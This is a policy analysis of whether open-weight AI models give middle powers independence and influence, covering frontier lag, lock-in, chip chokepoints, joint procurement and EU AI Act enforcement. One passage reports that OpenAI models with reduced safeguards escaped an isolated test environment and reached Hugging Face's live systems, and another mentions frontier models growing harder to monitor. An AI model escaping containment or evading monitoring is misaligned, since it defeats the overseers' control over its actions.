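To judge how much a lag in months matters, a government also needs to know how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the capability of the best closed models, such as the length of job they can finish unaided, doubles every d months, and open models trail by m months. The frontier is then ahead by a factor of 2^(m/d). The lags in the table below are measured, but the doubling times are illustrative because capability in general has no agreed unit.

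| Lag behind the frontier | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 months (ECI average, Edwards and Emberson) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 7 months (visual reasoning, Epoch AI) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |

An open developer could stay four months behind the frontier while the gap in capability widens. If the doubling time fell from twelve months to three, the frontier's lead would grow from 1.3 times to 2.5 times. Faster progress also widens the gap on the ECI, where the frontier has risen in a straight line rather than by doubling. A four-month lag equals nearly 5 points at the current pace of 14 points a year, but would equal only 2 at the pace of models without reasoning, which advanced by 6 points a year.

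None of these numbers measures usefulness, which depends on the task. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) call the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They combine this premium with the speed of progress to describe four possible worlds for middle powers.

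They use the name "Chokepoint World" for the combination of fast progress and a large premium. The names of the other three worlds suggest which of the remaining combinations each one describes. The last column gives the likely consequences for a state that relies on open models.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | A state that relies on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Its models keep working but soon fall far short of what others have. It needs frontier access, which Washington can ration. |
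| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | It has nearly the best models, like everyone else. The danger is that its rivals reorganise around them first. |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Open models cover routine work. It has time to bargain for the few uses that need the best. |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | A model downloaded today stays useful for years, and the gains go to whoever puts it to work. |

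Chokepoint World comes about if more computing power continues to bring large gains, if the leading laboratories learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, and if the United States maintains its lead in chips. All three conditions would badly hurt open models, because most of their developers have fewer chips than the American leaders and distillation is a cheap way to catch up. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of such a world in the June restrictions. They accept that the two variables are not independent, since growth in computing power can both speed up progress and widen the premium.

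The matrix casts doubt on the Tony Blair Institute's argument that investment in open source is worthwhile on every plausible path. In Chokepoint World, open tools and skilled people would keep some value, but they would not supply the capability that mattered most. In late 2026, progress is fast and the premium varies with the task, from small for routine coding to larger for cyber defence. A government can't choose its quadrant, so it needs to know which of its uses would suffer if the premium grew.

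### The argument over national models

One response is for a state to train its own model. The Tony Blair Institute thinks this is rarely a sound use of public money. Training at frontier scale takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power, scarce engineers and continuous research. A government-led model would almost certainly fall behind within months, and the same money could pay for data, tools or help for domestic firms. The country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. The Netherlands has chosen to build from scratch anyway, and some in Britain have called for a "UK DeepSeek".

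The November scores support the institute's argument about obsolescence. K2 Horizon comes from the United Arab Emirates, which has more money for AI than most middle powers, yet it scored 18 when the leaders were near 60. Reflection, from the United States, also scored 18, which shows that money and engineers do not guarantee success there either.

People who favour home-grown models have three main replies, the first of which concerns language. At the February 2026 summit panel transcribed by Digital Watch, the journalist Karen Hao described BigScience, in which more than a thousand researchers from 70 countries built an open language model and kept track of whose data went into it. She also described a Māori radio station in New Zealand that wanted to transcribe its archive, but there were too few fluent speakers to do it by hand. The station asked the community whether it wanted an AI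 tool, explained what data the tool would need, and collected enough recordings in a few days to train a speech-recognition model.

The station, however, built on DeepSpeech, an open model from Mozilla. This fits the institute's recommendation to adapt an existing open model to a country's language and culture, as it says India, the UAE and Sweden have done. The case for going beyond adaptation is strongest for languages that barely appear in existing models' training data.

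The second reply is about skills, where the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The institute says that a middle power needs the ability to build models more than the models themselves. But engineers who have only fine-tuned other people's models have not learned how to run a large pre-training job, and it is hard to see how they would learn without running one. This is a good reason to train a modest model and keep the team together, but it does not justify trying to match the frontier.

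The third reply is that a domestic model insures a country against being cut off from foreign AI. A downloaded copy of someone else's open model gives the same protection and costs less, since nobody can switch that off either. A domestic model would add protection only if foreign companies stopped releasing new open models, and even then its main value would be the team that could train the next one. Chatham House adds that a national model could build public trust, but doubts that middle powers can develop one without outside help.

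### Chips and clouds

Running a large model takes advanced chips, whoever trained it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, a common form of compression, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, several times what one chip holds. A ministry can download the model for free, but it needs a rack of these chips to run it and many more to serve a whole country.

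Countries with few advanced chips can use smaller models, though these trail the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Such a country can therefore have roughly last year's best AI, which may be enough for schools and tax offices.

American export controls on chips can limit what a middle power buys for itself, and they also affect its supply of Chinese models. In late November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, until 2027. The interval between Moonshot's releases could stretch from six months to a year or more. The controls can therefore slow the release of open models for everyone, even if downloads remain unrestricted.

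Most users rent their computers, and open weights give them a choice of host. Artificial Analysis lists more than a dozen companies besides Moonshot that host Kimi K3.1 Pro. A customer who has a dispute with one host can move to another and keep the same model, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may offer it. This choice is the best evidence for the third premise, that open models reduce dependence.

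But many of those hosts are American. According to Chatham House, Microsoft, Google and Amazon account for close to two-thirds of the American cloud market's projected revenue, and Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at an alternative, is troubled. In the June cut-off, the US government treated remote use of a model as an export. If it treated renting chips the same way, a foreign ministry running a Chinese open model in an American cloud could lose its service as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did.

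Local data centres offer some protection. Chatham House counts them as a partial gain in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them with foreign parts. A government that owns the building and the machines can keep running its existing models during a dispute, at least until the hardware wears out.

### How a free model creates dependence

The Tony Blair Institute believes that the United States and China both promote open models partly to get other countries to adopt American or Chinese technology. This can happen through either of the two kinds of lock-in the institute describes.

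Vertical lock-in, which spreads from the model down to the chips and cloud beneath it, deepens with time. Once a ministry has bought hardware or a cloud service that suits a free model, its engineers learn to use that system, and the ministry then seeks new equipment that is compatible with it. After a few years, the model is the easiest part to replace. Huawei bundles DeepSeek with its cloud service, which could start this process because customers pay for the cloud.

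Horizontal lock-in spreads through the applications built on a model. Developers write instructions that suit that model, fine-tune it on their own data, test their products against it, and connect it to other programs. This work loses some of its value when they switch to another family of models. Open weights let a firm keep using the old version until it is ready to move. But a firm that wants newer capabilities will usually take the next release from the same developer, because that upgrade takes the least work.

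Shared interfaces make it easier to switch models. The institute points to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, which lets a user swap one model for another without rebuilding all the connections. Competition law can also help. At the summit panel, Ravneet Kaur, who chairs the Competition Commission of India, listed lock-in and exclusive partnerships among the risks the commission found in its market study of AI. Those risks exist even when a model's weights are public.

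It is hard to tell from the available figures how far either kind of lock-in has gone. In February 2026 the Tony Blair Institute put Chinese models at 50 to 60 per cent of new open-model adoption and American ones at 25 to 30 per cent. It also reported that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama in total downloads and was the most common base for developers' new fine-tuned models.

Researchers usually measure adoption by counting downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Kaffee, who works for Hugging Face, and Longpre used these counts in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (2025) to trace how American companies lost their early dominance of open models and how Chinese companies rose from early 2025. They also found that models disclosing meaningful information about their training data made up less than 40 per cent of downloads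 by 2025, down from a majority in 2022.

Downloads are a rough guide to use. One company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated program may download the same file every night. People who use an open model through a hosting service are not counted. Hobbyists and small groups also repackage models to run on cheaper machines, so a Chinese or American model can reach its users under another name. The shares also cover only open models, so they do not mean that half the world's AI use is Chinese.

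The figures also don't show why developers choose a model. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that African developers choose on the practical grounds of affordability, access and agency. A developer in Nairobi who picks Qwen because it is cheap has not taken a side between Washington and Beijing, but thousands of such choices could still produce horizontal lock-in.

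At the same summit panel, Astha Kapoor warned that a story about adoption can divert poorer countries' resources from their structural problems. Kapoor was drawing partly on India's experience of building open digital infrastructure for more than a decade. High download figures also don't address this warning, because a country could lead the world in adoption while its clinics lacked nurses and most of the profit from its AI services went abroad.

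### If the companies stop releasing weights

Every open model in the table depends on its developer's decision to publish the weights, and companies can change their minds. Meta became known for open AI with Llama, but Epoch AI lists its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, under "API access" (use through a programming interface), not open weights. It listed Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba later published the weights of a very large Qwen3.8 model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights twelve days later. EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts future models into three tiers by how they compare with the strongest open model and the global frontier. One tier allows the release of weights under stated conditions.

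The US and Chinese governments both currently have reasons to want their companies to keep releasing open models. The Trump administration's 2025 AI action plan treats open models as a strategic asset, and China has used them to catch up. But if open source is a tool for challengers, as Anne Bouverot put it, a challenger that catches up needs it less. A government could also forbid the release of its companies' best models if it came to see them as dangerous or too useful to rivals.

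If Chinese companies alone stopped releasing open models, the best remaining ones would be American. By Raschka's count, the lag behind the frontier would roughly double, from 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 177 for Amazon's Ergo. If American companies alone stopped, users of the best open models would lose much less, since the leading one is Chinese. If both stopped, the best open model left in the November table would be Mistral Large 4, at 26 points.

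Copies already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind the frontier. At 14 points a year, the ECI gap would grow from 8 points to 22 after twelve months. With a doubling time of six months, the frontier's lead would grow from 1.6 times to 6.3 times. Engineers could slow the decline by fine-tuning on new data, and by distilling from newer closed models as long as their developers failed to prevent it. Existing translation and record-keeping services might be barely affected for a few years. A security agency would be affected much sooner, and if it could not get access to a closed frontier model, it would need someone in a middle power who still knew how to train one.

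## How open models could give a state influence over rules

Open models can help a government keep services such as its tax offices running. The fourth premise is that states that build and share these models also gain a say over the rules for AI. Advocates give four reasons. An open model gives a government a fallback in negotiations. Other countries may adopt the tests and tools it develops, and governments that buy together can set conditions for suppliers. Officials who have built and tested models may also be taken more seriously. Each would give a state a different kind of influence, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

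### A better outside option

An outside option is what a party can fall back on if a negotiation fails. Suppose a government values access to a frontier model at 100, in units that let it compare money with policy. If its only alternative is to go without, the supplier can demand concessions worth up to 100 before the government is better off walking away. If the government could use an open model worth 70 instead, it would lose only 30 by walking away, so it should refuse any demand above 30. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

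| Situation | Value of frontier access | Value of the fallback | Most the supplier can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| An open model is available | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| The same, but switching to it costs 20 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Both improve, the frontier by more | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Both double | 200 | 140 | 60 |

The last column shows Winter-Levy and colleagues' frontier premium, as one particular government would value it. It depends on the absolute gap between the two models' values, not their ratio. When the frontier model's value rises to 200 and the open model's to 110, the government has a much better fallback than before, but the supplier can demand three times as much. If both values double instead, the open model still has 70 per cent of the frontier model's value, but the most the supplier can demand also doubles. With the frontier model at 200, the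 open model would have to reach 170 to keep that maximum at 30.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, expect supplier states to ask for security commitments, aligned procurement or limits on cooperation with China in return for continued access. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of this kind. It had its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, but these could not substitute for the American chips it wanted for a five-gigawatt campus.

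The calculation also assumes that the supplier wants to sell. American developers do, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that their growing foreign revenue makes them reluctant to cut customers off. But a security worry led to the June cut-off, and there is no sign that a better offer from a foreign government could have resolved it. An open model would have reduced the loss, from 100 to 30 in the example, but would not have restored anyone's access.

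The fallback's value depends heavily on the task. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers also tried 41 recent flaws in a browser component. The most capable closed models used about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi K3 could not do this with any. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. Even so, a defence ministry bargaining over cyber tools has a much worse fallback than an education ministry bargaining over tutoring software.

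The United States may also be able to restrict the open models that a state would fall back on. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that both of a dependent state's options could then fall under the same jurisdiction, and they advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the machines to run them. Leicht argues in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that it is risky to rely on open source at all, partly because followers catch up more easily early in a technical paradigm than late. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, is more hopeful about how quickly open models catch up, but qualifies this with "for now".

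An example from ordinary software shows how an outside option can help a buyer bargain. In 2003 Microsoft asked the city of Munich for $36.6 million to upgrade 14,000 computers, and the city began to lean towards Linux, the free operating system. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, went to see the mayor. According to USA Today's *Linux Took on Microsoft, and Won Big in Munich*, the company then cut its price to $31.9 million and later to $23.7 million, 35 per cent below the first offer. Munich chose Linux anyway. A case study by the European Commission (2011) quotes the project's deputy coordinator, who said Microsoft had shown the city "what it means to be dependent on a vendor". In 2017 the council voted to go back to Windows.

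Munich's bargaining position got it a large discount from Microsoft, but it did not change what the company charged Hamburg or how the company designed Windows. Open models similarly let a government refuse terms, which is valuable, but they do not let it set terms for anyone else.

If enough customers can leave, a supplier may soften its terms for everybody. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported in July that the American restrictions were increasing businesses' interest in open alternatives, which gives Washington a commercial reason for restraint. But leaving is slow. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein took two years to move some 30,000 civil servants from Microsoft's office and collaboration tools to open-source ones, and it has only now begun to replace Windows. Its digitisation minister told The Economist (*America Inc has a tight grip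 on allied governments*, 2026) that other states send questions every week, so the state has gained some influence, though over other customers rather than the supplier.

### Tests and tools that others adopt

To change what others do, a state needs to offer something they want to use. The Tony Blair Institute puts much of its hope in benchmarks for particular sectors, written by the regulators and professional bodies that know the work. A medical college, for example, might write a test of whether a system finds cancers in the kind of scans hospitals actually take. Developers who want to sell to those hospitals would prepare for the test. A second country might adopt it because that costs less than writing its own, and firms could then sell in both countries on one set of results. Once enough countries used the test, whoever maintained it would in effect decide which systems were good enough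 for hospitals in all of them.

Each step is plausible, but the institute cites no AI benchmark from a middle power that has completed them all. Britain's testing work comes closest to evidence. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. Other governments could therefore read a measurement of the model's hacking skills before they had to decide how to treat it, but the testers had no power to stop the release.

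Britain also did this without an open model of its own, through a team that knew how to test other people's models. Open weights make such a team more independent, because it can run a model on its own machines without asking the developer and can repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. A team that relies on a closed model's interface needs the developer's cooperation and may find that the model has changed. Open models therefore help a state gain influence this way, even if it builds none itself.

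Scikit-learn, the French machine-learning library, standardised the way many people train and evaluate simpler models, and users now download it 150 million times a month. Its maintainers persuaded the French government that everyday tools deserve public money as much as high-profile models do. The library is probably the best example of a middle power's open AI software changing how people work around the world, but nobody has shown that it gave France a larger role in writing any country's AI rules.

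### What a permissive licence gives up

One objection is that leverage depends on being able to grant or withhold something, and a state that has published a model's weights under a permissive licence can no longer withhold them. It can't threaten to take the model back from a government that ignores its views on safety.

Stricter licences don't help much. Foster lists several that developers have tried. Meta's licence for Llama allowed free use only to companies with fewer than 700 million users and barred them from training other language models on Llama's output. Google extended its licence for Gemma to any model trained on Gemma's output. But the owner usually has to discover a breach and act on it, which Foster considers a relatively weak way to bind anyone. If India released a model on condition that users followed Indian safety rules, it would probably have to go to a Brazilian court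 to stop a company in Brazil that ignored the condition. The condition would also drive many users to a model without one.

Influence may come from the work done around the model. Foster argues that companies such as Meta release models partly so that wide adoption will let them shape the field's standards and norms, while others give away one layer of the technology and keep control of the next. Google designed TensorFlow, its free library for building AI models, to work well with its own chips, which brought customers to its cloud. Amazon offers rivals' open models on computers it controls.

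This reply works better for companies than for states. Google had chips and cloud services to sell alongside the free tool, and most middle powers have neither. A state can instead pay for maintenance. Maintainers decide which changes go into the next version of a tool, what its default settings are and how quickly it drops an unsafe feature. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already funds this work for ordinary software. It picks libraries that many systems depend on and few people look after, then pays for engineering, security audits and fellowships for the maintainers. Extending this funding to AI evaluation tools would cost little by the standards of AI policy.

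Maintainers have limited power because anyone who dislikes their decisions can copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. A state that funds maintenance can therefore steer a project only in directions that most users will accept.

### Who gained from the internet and Linux

Advocates of open AI often cite history. Digital Watch's *The strategic shift toward open-source AI* reports Jovan Kurbalija's view that open systems tend to win, as the internet's TCP/IP protocols did against a rival called OSI and Linux did against costly proprietary systems.

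The first example supports a different conclusion, because OSI and TCP/IP were both open standards. Any company could build to OSI, which the International Organization for Standardization and the UN's telecommunications agency began developing in 1977 with the backing of governments in Europe and elsewhere. TCP/IP grew out of research for the US Department of Defense. It spread fast, and by the mid-1990s it was dominant and the standard drawn up by official bodies had lost.

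Influence over the internet's protocols went to the people who built and ran networks with them. Their main forum is the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers take part as individuals and no state has a vote. Americans had a head start because their government had funded the early work and their universities and companies were already using it. Other countries gained influence by employing engineers who brought proposals that worked. Middle powers can do the same, and several contribute far more to open-source software than their populations would suggest. But a foreign ministry can't direct this process, and the influence often belongs to the engineer or the employer more than to the country.

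Linux is an even clearer example. Linus Torvalds began writing it as a student in Helsinki in 1991. It now runs much of the world's computing, but Finland has no special influence over it. Torvalds and the other maintainers decide which changes go in, and large technology companies pay many of them. Governments did get a free operating system and more bargaining power with Microsoft, as Munich's discount showed. The analogy with AI models is imperfect because thousands of volunteers can improve Linux a few lines at a time, whereas a new frontier model needs one very expensive training run.

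### Buying together

Governments tried to use their purchasing to promote the OSI network protocols. Britain published a purchasing specification for OSI in 1988 and started work with France and West Germany on a European version. The United States followed with its own requirement in 1990. Suppliers joined formal tests to show that their products complied. The requirements led companies to offer OSI, but the protocols still failed to catch on because governments could not make the rest of the market want them.

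This precedent is relevant to the most developed proposal for joint buying, which Brookings published in September 2026. For a set period, Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would each commit a fixed share of their public purchasing in named categories to suppliers from across the coalition. Critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics would come first. The commitments would be binding and reciprocal, so Japanese and Korean firms could compete for European contracts, and European firms for Japanese and Korean ones.

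Public purchasing is attractive because of its scale. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, or 13.6 per cent of the EU's GDP. By comparison, at most €10 billion of public money is on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. Moving even 1 per cent of public purchasing to AI would involve twice that amount, most of which governments already spend. However, much of the €2 trillion goes on roads, buildings and the like, so the part that could ever buy AI is far smaller than the total. Brookings also expects firm orders to give suppliers revenue that they can borrow against, as launch customers did for Airbus. Early use would produce industrial data that competitors lack.

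The hard part is keeping members to their promises. Under the proposal, members who contributed money, technology, data or orders would get matching rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property, and members who stopped contributing would lose access. Large allocations would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them. Brookings contrasts Airbus, a company with a balance sheet, orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, which had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. Brookings suggests starting small, with a joint project built around Noetra, a Japanese effort to develop AI for robots and factories that 44 companies and organisations have backed.

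Trade law is another constraint, because the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and the EU's own rules limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers. Brookings wants governments to make full use of the security exceptions and to base their criteria on security, performance and reciprocity instead of nationality alone. Washington might still retaliate, for instance by attaching conditions to chip licences.

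The Tony Blair Institute also wants middle powers to buy together, but it opposes fixed shares. It reads the evidence as showing that quotas forcing governments to adopt open source tend not to work, and it would have officials judge each case on performance, cost and the skills available. The two proposals are not completely opposed, since the institute objects to quotas for a kind of software while Brookings wants commitments to a group of suppliers. Either kind of binding share gives suppliers confidence by taking choice away from the buyer, who may later want it back. Governments that committed early to OSI, for example, had chosen the wrong technology.

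Joint buying, when it works, does more than an outside option can. A large buyer can require every bidder to pass certain tests, document its training data or let customers move to another supplier. If the contracts are big enough, companies may find it easier to build one compliant version for all their customers, which extends the requirement to buyers outside the coalition. A frontier developer with plenty of other customers can still decline to bid, so joint buying has the most influence over firms that need the business.

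None of this depends on the coalition building open models. Brookings is mainly concerned with industrial AI and with preserving coalition members' freedom to choose, and would have them use American or Chinese open-weight models wherever they can adapt them cheaply and safely. Open models are more closely tied to influence in Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which considers a "third stack" of open models and diverse hardware as an alternative to the American and Chinese ones. It finds this viable only if a coalition of middle powers agrees on standards for procurement and deployment. In that version, the coalition gains influence by buying open models.

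### Authority from having built and tested

Open models could also help a state build the expertise to shape rules. Schwab and colleagues count some say over what developers "must demonstrate" as part of a middle power's influence. To write such a requirement, officials need to know what a test can show and how a developer might get round it. People who have trained, adapted and attacked models know this much better than people who have only read about them.

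Experience can also show what draft rules leave out. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company thought was an isolated test environment, got out and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a sign that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how they deploy and contain them. Any organisation can practise containment on its own machines with an open model. A country whose engineers had done so could make specific proposals at a summit.

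This kind of authority is fairly cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the staff to do it cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that fine-tuning a national model costs single-digit millions. The authority is also hard to measure. South Korea's science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, an impressive number for the country's size. It is much harder to say whether that has won Seoul a single clause in an international text. Expertise can get a proposal taken seriously, but governments with more at stake can still reject it.

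### What DeepSeek's success has brought Beijing

China should be the first place to look for evidence that wide use of open models gives a state influence over rules, because its models lead in new adoption. In May 2025, four months after DeepSeek released R1, The Diplomat's *Is China Building the Future of AI Governance Through Open-Source Modeling?* argued that exporting open models could extend China's influence over norms. It connected these exports with China's diplomacy at the United Nations and with Xi Jinping's statement to the G20 that AI "should not be a game of rich countries". It identified no standard or treaty text that had changed because of an open model, though such a change was hardly possible so soon after R1's release.

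China's open models have so far affected policy mostly in the United States. The Biden administration had favoured closed models, but the Trump administration endorsed open ones in July 2025. Digital Watch presents the release of DeepSeek's R1 and that endorsement as a single turning point. American companies had their own reasons to want the change, but competition from China very likely helped. China influenced a rival's policy without negotiating, though the resulting policy was an American effort to win back users from Chinese models.

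By July 2026, Chinese models had supporters in the United States. When reports of possible restrictions came out that month, the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It asked that American builders keep their access to open models already available worldwide, with safeguards proportionate to the risk. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and others published a joint statement arguing that open weights help security because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying in the other direction. Chinese diplomats could not have assembled such a coalition, but its members wanted to keep using good, cheap models and were not asking Washington to adopt Chinese rules.

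The association's letter also shows the limit of this influence. The association accepted stricter requirements for models that a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction controls or operates remotely, but wanted none where an American firm runs public weights on its own machines and no foreign control or data exposure remains. Some European countries have made a similar distinction in practice by banning DeepSeek's own service over privacy and data transfers. Chinese models are therefore most acceptable abroad where Beijing has the least control over them, which is the licence objection on a larger scale.

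The link between use and influence is even weaker elsewhere if most developers choose models for practical reasons, as Munga describes developers in Africa doing. Governments have joined China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation, but a state can join for trade or aid without running a Chinese model.

China has better open models and far more users than any middle power is likely to have soon. Nearly two years after DeepSeek released R1, China's clearest gains are in how other governments treat open models, and it is hard to find an agreed rule that resulted from its models. The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A middle power that publishes a good model can expect some goodwill and a better fallback. To get others to follow a particular rule, it will also need a test they trust or a contract they want to win.

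## Leverage that does not come from models

Some middle powers already have things that the United States and China need far more than another good open model. Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies supply parts of the chip industry that American AI developers cannot do without. The European Union sets the conditions for selling to about 450 million people. A few states, such as Singapore, work closely with both Washington and Beijing and could vouch for one to the other. In theory these give more leverage than an open model, but each either harms the country that uses it or works only if others cooperate.

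### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The best-known chokepoint is lithography, the step in chipmaking that uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government licenses exports of these machines and can refuse a sale on its own. But it would struggle to approve a sale that the US government opposed because, as Brookings notes, US export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment that companies build abroad with American technology.

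Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu and JSR lead the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuit patterns on chips, and Japan makes a large share of the world's silicon wafers. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors, and the main alternative supplier is the American company Micron. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) puts South Korea's share of the whole memory market at over 60 per cent.

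A cut-off in materials or memory would hurt AI chip production within months, because factories use up photoresists and wafers continuously and nobody can finish an AI processor without memory. A ban on new lithography machines would at first only limit expansion, because chipmakers would keep running the machines they own until those needed parts or servicing.

Using this leverage would also hurt the country that holds it. SK Hynix and Samsung would lose some of their best customers. To hurt American AI developers, ASML would have to stop supplying TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their chips, but TSMC also makes the chips that Europe and Japan want. If Japan withheld photoresists from the factories that make Nvidia's processors, it would hurt Noetra, the Japanese robotics project, which plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 of them.

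Customers also look for other suppliers once a government has threatened them. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, the South Korean government paid domestic firms to develop substitutes, and Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after relations improved, but by then Korean buyers were getting some of these materials elsewhere.

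Washington could retaliate much harder than Seoul did. According to Brookings, it might attach conditions to licences for advanced processors, tighten cloud contracts, put pressure on security relationships or impose tariffs on chips. Brookings advises middle powers to let mutual dependence restrain everyone rather than use their position in the supply chain to apply pressure. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", though he fears governments might do it anyway if AI damaged their economies badly enough.

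Most holders of these chokepoints have also joined Pax Silica, a supply-chain group that Washington runs. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and, since June 2026, the EU. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling signatories that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The letter may never have been sent. Its immediate target was China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers.

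Chokepoints are therefore better for deterrence than for shaping rules. A Korean threat to stop memory chip exports might be believable if the United States had already cut Korea off from AI, but much less so as a way to make an American company run more safety tests.

### The Brussels effect and the EU AI Act

Market access is easier to use, because a regulator can attach conditions to it without stopping trade. The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad. A company that sells in Europe has to follow EU rules. If one version of a product costs less than two, the company follows those rules everywhere, and other governments may then copy them. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, spread this way. After firms rebuilt their systems for storing data and recording consent, they had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets.

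Researchers disagree about whether AI companies will do the same. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that AI rules are easier to satisfy one market at a time. A developer can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers the full documentation and others the minimum. Writing a second set of documents costs little once the developer has paid for the model. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so separate versions would be expensive and the code becomes a global baseline for companies that sign it.

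Each argument fits a different kind of duty. A company can confine paperwork, such as a summary of training data, to Europe, but a safeguard trained into the weights probably goes to every customer. A developer can also keep a model out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its new Llama models that could interpret images, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model carries systemic risk, the developer must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission says that most of the developers concerned have signed the Code of Practice, which explains how to meet these duties. Schwab and colleagues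 point out that the code binds only its signatories and that no official technical standard for these models exists yet.

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year, until 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission can have a model taken off the market. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose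 models.

Enforcement has started gently. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

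The Commission's first choice is still technical discussions with developers, perhaps partly because it has few staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post.

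An open letter from Pour Demain, The Future Society and other groups urges EU leaders to have the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

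The EU can already make American companies answer questions about their frontier models, which is more than any middle power has achieved by publishing an open model. But it has not yet shown that it can make a company change a model at serious cost to the company.

### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Few other middle powers have tried to use their markets like this. Schwab and colleagues searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in their twenty jurisdictions, up to 30 July 2026. They split these documents into individual provisions and kept those that dealt with general-purpose AI and fell into one of four areas, ranging from assessing a model's risks to reporting an accident. If a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

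| Area | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
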